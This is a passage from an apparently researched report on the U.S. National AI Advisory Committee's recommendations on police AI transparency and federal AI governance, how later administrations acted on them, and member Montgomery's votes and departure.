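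The subcommittee brought its first four papers to the public meeting of 22 February 2024. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligance Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) list each member's vote by name, and Montgomery appears to have attended in person. One paper was a roadmap for the subcommittee's future work that classified police uses of AI and the legal and ethical questions they raise. The other three were proposals to make federal law enforcement more open about its use of AI.

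Two of these concerned the AI use case inventory. Agencies could leave out AI in "common commercial products", an exception that might cover powerful software just because anyone can buy it. The subcommittee wanted law enforcement agencies to list any such product they used in ways that affect people's rights or safety. Some committee members asked why the subcommittee didn't propose a new rule instead. Subcommittee members replied that the inventory applies to every federal agency, and that they would rather clarify an existing exception than disrupt the whole system.

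The other exception covered "sensitive" law enforcement uses, for which there were no standard criteria. Under the proposal, an agency could claim this exception only if disclosure would substantially undermine investigations or put officers or the public at risk. The agency would have to document its reasons and get approval from its chief AI officer. Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS asked whether the proposal might hinder investigations by revealing what agencies could do. Subcommittee members answered that inventories contain very little detail about each tool, so the risk was generally low. The members softened one part of the proposal, replacing "external review" with "oversight" to make clear that government officials would do the checking.

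Finally, the subcommittee wanted agencies to publish policies on how they use high-risk AI. David Danks, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that this could conflict with keeping sensitive tools secret. The members agreed that agencies should write a policy for every high-risk tool but publish it only if the tool belongs in the public inventory, so the policy for a tool that qualifies for the sensitive exception could also be secret. O'Sullivan asked for more detail on how agencies keep and share data, which the subcommittee agreed to add. She also asked whether agencies should tell criminal defendants when AI had helped build the case against them. The subcommittee left that for possible future work.

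| Paper | Approve | Approve with edits | Recused | Not present or no response | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | 1 | 18 | 0 | 5 | Approve |
| Commercial products exception | 7 | 11 | 1 | 5 | Approve |
| Sensitive law enforcement exception | 0 | 16 | 1 | 7 | Approve with edits |
| Public use policies | 0 | 15 | 0 | 8 | Not listed |

Nobody voted against any of the papers. Montgomery was the only member to approve the roadmap without edits. She may have preferred the original wording, or she may just have answered "approve" when the chair called her name. The minutes contain no remarks attributed to her in the debate and no explanation of how a plain approval differed in practice when most members wanted changes.

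Montgomery's name does not appear among the votes or the absentees in the last tally, which adds up to 23 instead of 24. She may have left the room, or the note-taker may have missed her vote. A clerical error is plausible because all four lists include Sayan Chakraborty of Workday, whose term had ended in January, according to the committee's website.

Llorens and Ayanna Howard, an engineering dean at Ohio State University, recused themselves, Llorens on commercial products and Howard on sensitive law enforcement. The minutes give no reasons. Montgomery did not recuse herself from any vote in which she is listed. This does not show that she had no financial interest, because the conflict rules allow members to work on many matters that affect a whole industry.

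The votes show that she supported the roadmap and greater openness about law enforcement AI on at least two specific points. This fits her Senate testimony, in which she named law enforcement as a high-risk use. But because there were no opposing votes and no recorded argument from her, the votes are weak evidence of her influence or of how strongly she held these views.

### Ten priorities for the Trump administration

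The committee gained four new members in September 2024, and the original members' terms were due to end in April 2025. Before then, it prepared advice for President Trump's second administration. The draft, NAIAC (2025), is dated 22 January 2025, two days after the inauguration, and covers ten priorities.

| Priority | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Workforce | A summit of federal, state and local governments; coordinated help for workers whom AI displaces |
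| Awareness and literacy | A national campaign to teach the basics of AI |
| Education | A version of the NIST framework for schools; events to develop and test teaching tools |
| Science | A funding strategy across research agencies |
| Health | A subcommittee on the use of health data; a revived task force on health technology |
| Government | Full staffing for the National AI Initiative Office; a common system for testing AI models |
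| Small businesses and nonprofits | A task force to share tools and examples |
| Governance | Public guidelines on model security; more funding for NIST and the AI Safety Institute; international alignment |
| The American people | A large project to meet a public need that companies neglect; a public call for comments |
| Law enforcement | A White House task force on AI-driven threats to personal digital safety |

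The committee had already asked for more staff at the National AI Initiative Office in 2023 and proposed a literacy campaign later that year. The testing system would build on FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services.

The members presented the recommendations in a new way, writing that they had designed them to fit the new administration's stated priorities and repeatedly citing orders from Trump's first term. They also credited him with signing, in December 2019, the Act that created the committee, but the Act became law about a year later, over his veto.

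The committee's law enforcement proposals a year earlier had been about how agencies use AI on the public, but the new one was about protecting the public from other people who misuse AI. The draft still described governance as necessary for "protecting rights", but none of its main proposals dealt with civil rights enforcement or the transparency of police AI. The committee may have concluded that such proposals had little chance with the new administration, though it gave no explanation.

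The committee voted for the draft on 28 January, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). Montgomery was still a member, and the governance proposals overlapped with the work of both her groups. It is unclear whether she helped write them or took part in the vote.

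## What the government did with the advice, and the end of Montgomery's service

In its second annual report, published in May 2024, the committee wrote that the Biden administration had "fulfilled and operationalized many priorities" from its first report. It was referring mainly to Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. The order set more than 100 requirements for federal agencies, according to *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The committee also pointed to a memo of 28 March 2024 in which OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies how to govern their own use of AI.

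NAIAC listed nine pairs, each matching something in the first report with a government action. Biden signed the order about four months after the committee announced that report, so White House staff had time to use it. But the members called the actions only "corresponding", and none of the passages they quoted from the order mentions the committee. NAIAC made a stronger claim in a one-page summary of its work, saying the order had "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations". The only outside acknowledgment the members reported involved a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which they said cited their work as a foundation.

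The advice also had one formal route into policy. The National AI Initiative Act requires the interagency committee that writes the national AI research strategy to consider NAIAC's recommendations, as GAO noted, but the committee does not have to follow them.

### How close the matches were

The order matched the committee's advice most closely on agency leadership. The committee had wanted a senior official in charge of AI at every major agency, and the order required each agency to designate a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer to coordinate its use of AI, promote innovation and manage risks. In 2024 the committee described its proposal in similar terms, though by then it had seen the order. It listed no counterpart to the Chief Responsible AI Officer it had suggested for the center of government.

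The White House AI Council is a looser match for the Emerging Technology Council. The committee had proposed a body that would cover new technology in general and give civil rights equal weight. The order's council dealt only with AI, and its job was to coordinate agencies and make sure they carried out AI policy, including the order itself. Because the order gave agencies more than 100 tasks to keep track of, the White House could easily have come up with a council on its own.

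The committee had asked for a few agencies to pilot the NIST framework. The members wrote that the order called on several agencies, including the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, to adopt it. This is the only one of the nine pairs where they didn't quote the order. They also didn't mention any requirement to report the results, which was the main point of a pilot.

Of the committee's recommendations that match the order, the one on the research resource has the best evidence about what led the government to act, and that evidence points to another body. The order launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and tied it to earlier advice from the NAIRR Task Force. Congress had created the task force in the same Act as the committee, with 12 members from government, universities and private organizations, according to the U.S. Code. NAIAC did not originate the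 idea, but it had urged the government to carry out the task force's plan, and its support may have helped.

The order only weakly matches the committee's advice on the federal workforce. The committee's biggest proposal was a Digital Service Academy, whereas the order told officials to identify where the government most needed AI talent and how to hire it faster. On immigration, the committee had complained about the H-1B visa cap and green card quotas. The passage it quoted from the order told the Secretary of Homeland Security to review other routes, such as those for people of extraordinary ability and startup founders, and a review does not by itself lower any barrier.

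The committee interpreted the government's response to its advice most generously on climate. It had recommended an international coalition to use AI on climate and sustainability. It cited, as the matching government action, an instruction to the Energy Department to seek partners for building AI models for science, energy and national security.

The ninth pair matched the four members' call for a rights-based approach, which was not a committee recommendation, with the order's commitments to civil rights and workers' rights and with the OMB memo. The memo listed uses of AI presumed to affect people's rights or safety, and required agencies to assess such systems before using them. But the four had modeled their call on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so the White House may have influenced them rather than the reverse. The one-page summary left this pair out. The committee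 did not match any other member's personal statement, including Montgomery's, with a government action.

### What survived after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced the 2024 memo with M-25-21, which kept the Chief AI Officers. According to GAO, the new memo also required OMB to convene a council of these officers, and required agencies to publish AI strategies by 30 September 2025 and write policies on generative AI. A section on public trust requires OMB to tell agencies how to summarize and justify each "determination and waiver", so the memo probably kept some safeguards that allow formal exceptions.

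The Chief AI Officers have therefore lasted under two presidents with very different views on AI. They are the most durable of the government actions that matched the committee's advice, though both administrations may have wanted them for ordinary management reasons, regardless of that advice. Having an officer doesn't guarantee that an agency will do what the rules require. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting their AI requirements, and by July 2025 agencies had carried out four.

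The AI use case inventories survived too, because Congress had put them into law in 2022. The law still protects sensitive law enforcement information. It is unclear whether OMB narrowed that exception as the committee, with Montgomery voting in favor, proposed in February 2024.

The White House AI Council fared worse. It depended on the revoked order, and GAO did not include it among the ten bodies overseeing or advising on federal AI in 2025. In October 2026 Trump announced a new White House task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026), and it had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*,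 2026). The task force has senior leaders, as the committee wanted for the council it proposed. But an intelligence chief is an unlikely choice to lead a body meant to give civil rights equal weight, and nothing suggests that anyone had the committee's proposal in mind.

The AI Safety Institute kept its place inside NIST but got a new name and mission. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that January, lists CAISI's six tasks:

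- acting as the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research
- evaluating what AI systems can do and the national security risks they pose, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons
- leading evaluations of American and adversary systems
- coordinating evaluation methods with other agencies
- making voluntary agreements with AI companies
- helping NIST write guidelines and lead on international standards

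CAISI partly meets the committee's wish for a public body that could do important testing itself. It fits less well with the broad view of AI safety in the May 2024 paper to which Montgomery contributed. None of CAISI's six tasks mentions discrimination or everyday errors. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, describes tests of models' abilities in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and of their dangers in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

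CAISI also still draws on outsiders. In December 2025 it was looking for experts through guest research posts, work with nonprofits and federal hiring, ExecutiveGov reported. The institute's consortium, whose influence had worried the committee, continues as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST wants it to help develop better ways of measuring AI.

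The research resource has done fairly well. The National Science Foundation launched the pilot in 2024. America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, supported a lasting version, and the foundation then announced an operations center to build on the pilot. The CREATE AI Act would formally establish the resource. The House Science Committee approved the bill in 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, but Congress had not passed it as of January 2026, according to the committee.

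The NIST framework is still voluntary. The Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies could still use the framework to look for unlawful bias, but the change would move away from the "rights-respecting" approach the committee recommended in October 2023.

Some of the committee's ten priorities for the new administration also resemble later policy. The committee had asked for a national literacy campaign and more AI education, and in April 2025 Trump created an AI Education Task Force and a Presidential AI Challenge for students and educators. It had also asked for a public call for comments, and the Action Plan drew on more than 10,000 comments. But Trump signed the order that led to the plan on 23 January, five days before the committee voted, so the vote can't have prompted the order.

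### Proposals without a counterpart

There is no sign that the government has created the Digital Service Academy, the central Chief Responsible AI Officer or the pilot system for reporting harm from AI. The closest match to the reporting system is probably the Action Plan's recommendation that NIST and CAISI strengthen the government's response to AI incidents. That recommendation is more like the committee's idea of a rapid response team than a system in which ordinary users could file reports.

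In 2024 the committee also did not claim success for its proposals on more civil rights staff at the Justice Department, on civil investigative demands in discrimination cases, or on better labor market data. In January 2025 it was still asking for full staffing at the National AI Initiative Office, so the Biden administration had apparently not met that request either. Several of these proposals needed funding or legislation from Congress, which an executive order could not provide.

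### The committee since early 2025

The committee seems to have stopped working, though nobody has abolished it. Its last meeting with a public record was the online session of 28 January 2025. The NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Draft Agenda* (2025) allotted one hour to the meeting, including fifty minutes to debate and vote on the advice to Trump. Vogel, the chair, hoped the ten priorities would be "the start of a dialog" with the administration, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025). FedScoop also reported that the link to members' biographies on the committee's page now led to the White House website.

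As of 22 July 2026, NIST's official page for the committee listed no scheduled meetings and no members, and anyone who wanted a list of members had to email NIST. The 2024 charter calls for at least two meetings a year, so the committee fell short in 2025 if the January session was its only one.

The committee still exists on paper. Congress exempted it from the rule that federal advisory committees expire unless the government renews them, and its charter runs until September 2028, according to NIST. This legal status probably protected it. In February 2025, Commerce closed 14 committees that it was free to close, and another four ended that September, but the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* still lists NAIAC without marking it as terminated. Across the government, the second Trump administration has ended more than 100 science-focused committees, according to an analysis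 in *Nature* cited in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026).

It is less clear whether the committee still has enough members to function. NIST (2025) invited nominations that April, but in a routine notice covering ten committees. In a later call, issued after the Action Plan came out, NIST added that members might advise on the plan's subjects, which suggests that officials had at least considered using the committee again. According to the Department of Commerce, the four people who joined in September 2024 received three-year terms, so they could serve until September 2027. But the charter requires at least nine members, so the committee is too small if Commerce let the original members' terms run out and appointed nobody new. Vogel's biography for an education conference, the ASU+GSV Summit's *Miriam Vogel*, describes her time as chair in the past tense.

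In March 2026, Trump appointed the first members of a different outside panel, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as announced in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). When GAO described the council in 2025, one of its co-chairs was the President's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The administration therefore has another group to ask about AI, and less need to revive a committee whose original members the Biden administration chose.

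### When Montgomery left

No source gives an end date for Montgomery's membership. Her three-year term should have ended around mid-April 2025. The charter allowed a second term, but there is no sign that she received one.

About a month later, she started at General Motors as chief privacy and trust officer and assistant general counsel. Her biography from NACD, an association of corporate directors, says her first week began on 12 May. Bloomberg Law reported the move on 13 May, and an IBM spokesman confirmed that she had left. Changing employers would not in itself have ended her committee membership, because she served in an individual capacity. She more likely left the committee because her term ended.

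She could also have left earlier, either by resigning or by being removed by the Secretary of Commerce, at whose discretion members serve. Bloomberg Law wrote that she served "during the Biden administration". Taken literally, that means she left by 20 January 2025, but the committee's draft advice to Trump still listed her on 22 January. The NACD biography describes her service in the past tense, so she had probably left by the time she joined General Motors.

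Montgomery does not appear to have commented publicly on the committee since then. The biography mentions it in one sentence, which describes its job of advising the President but not its recommendations.
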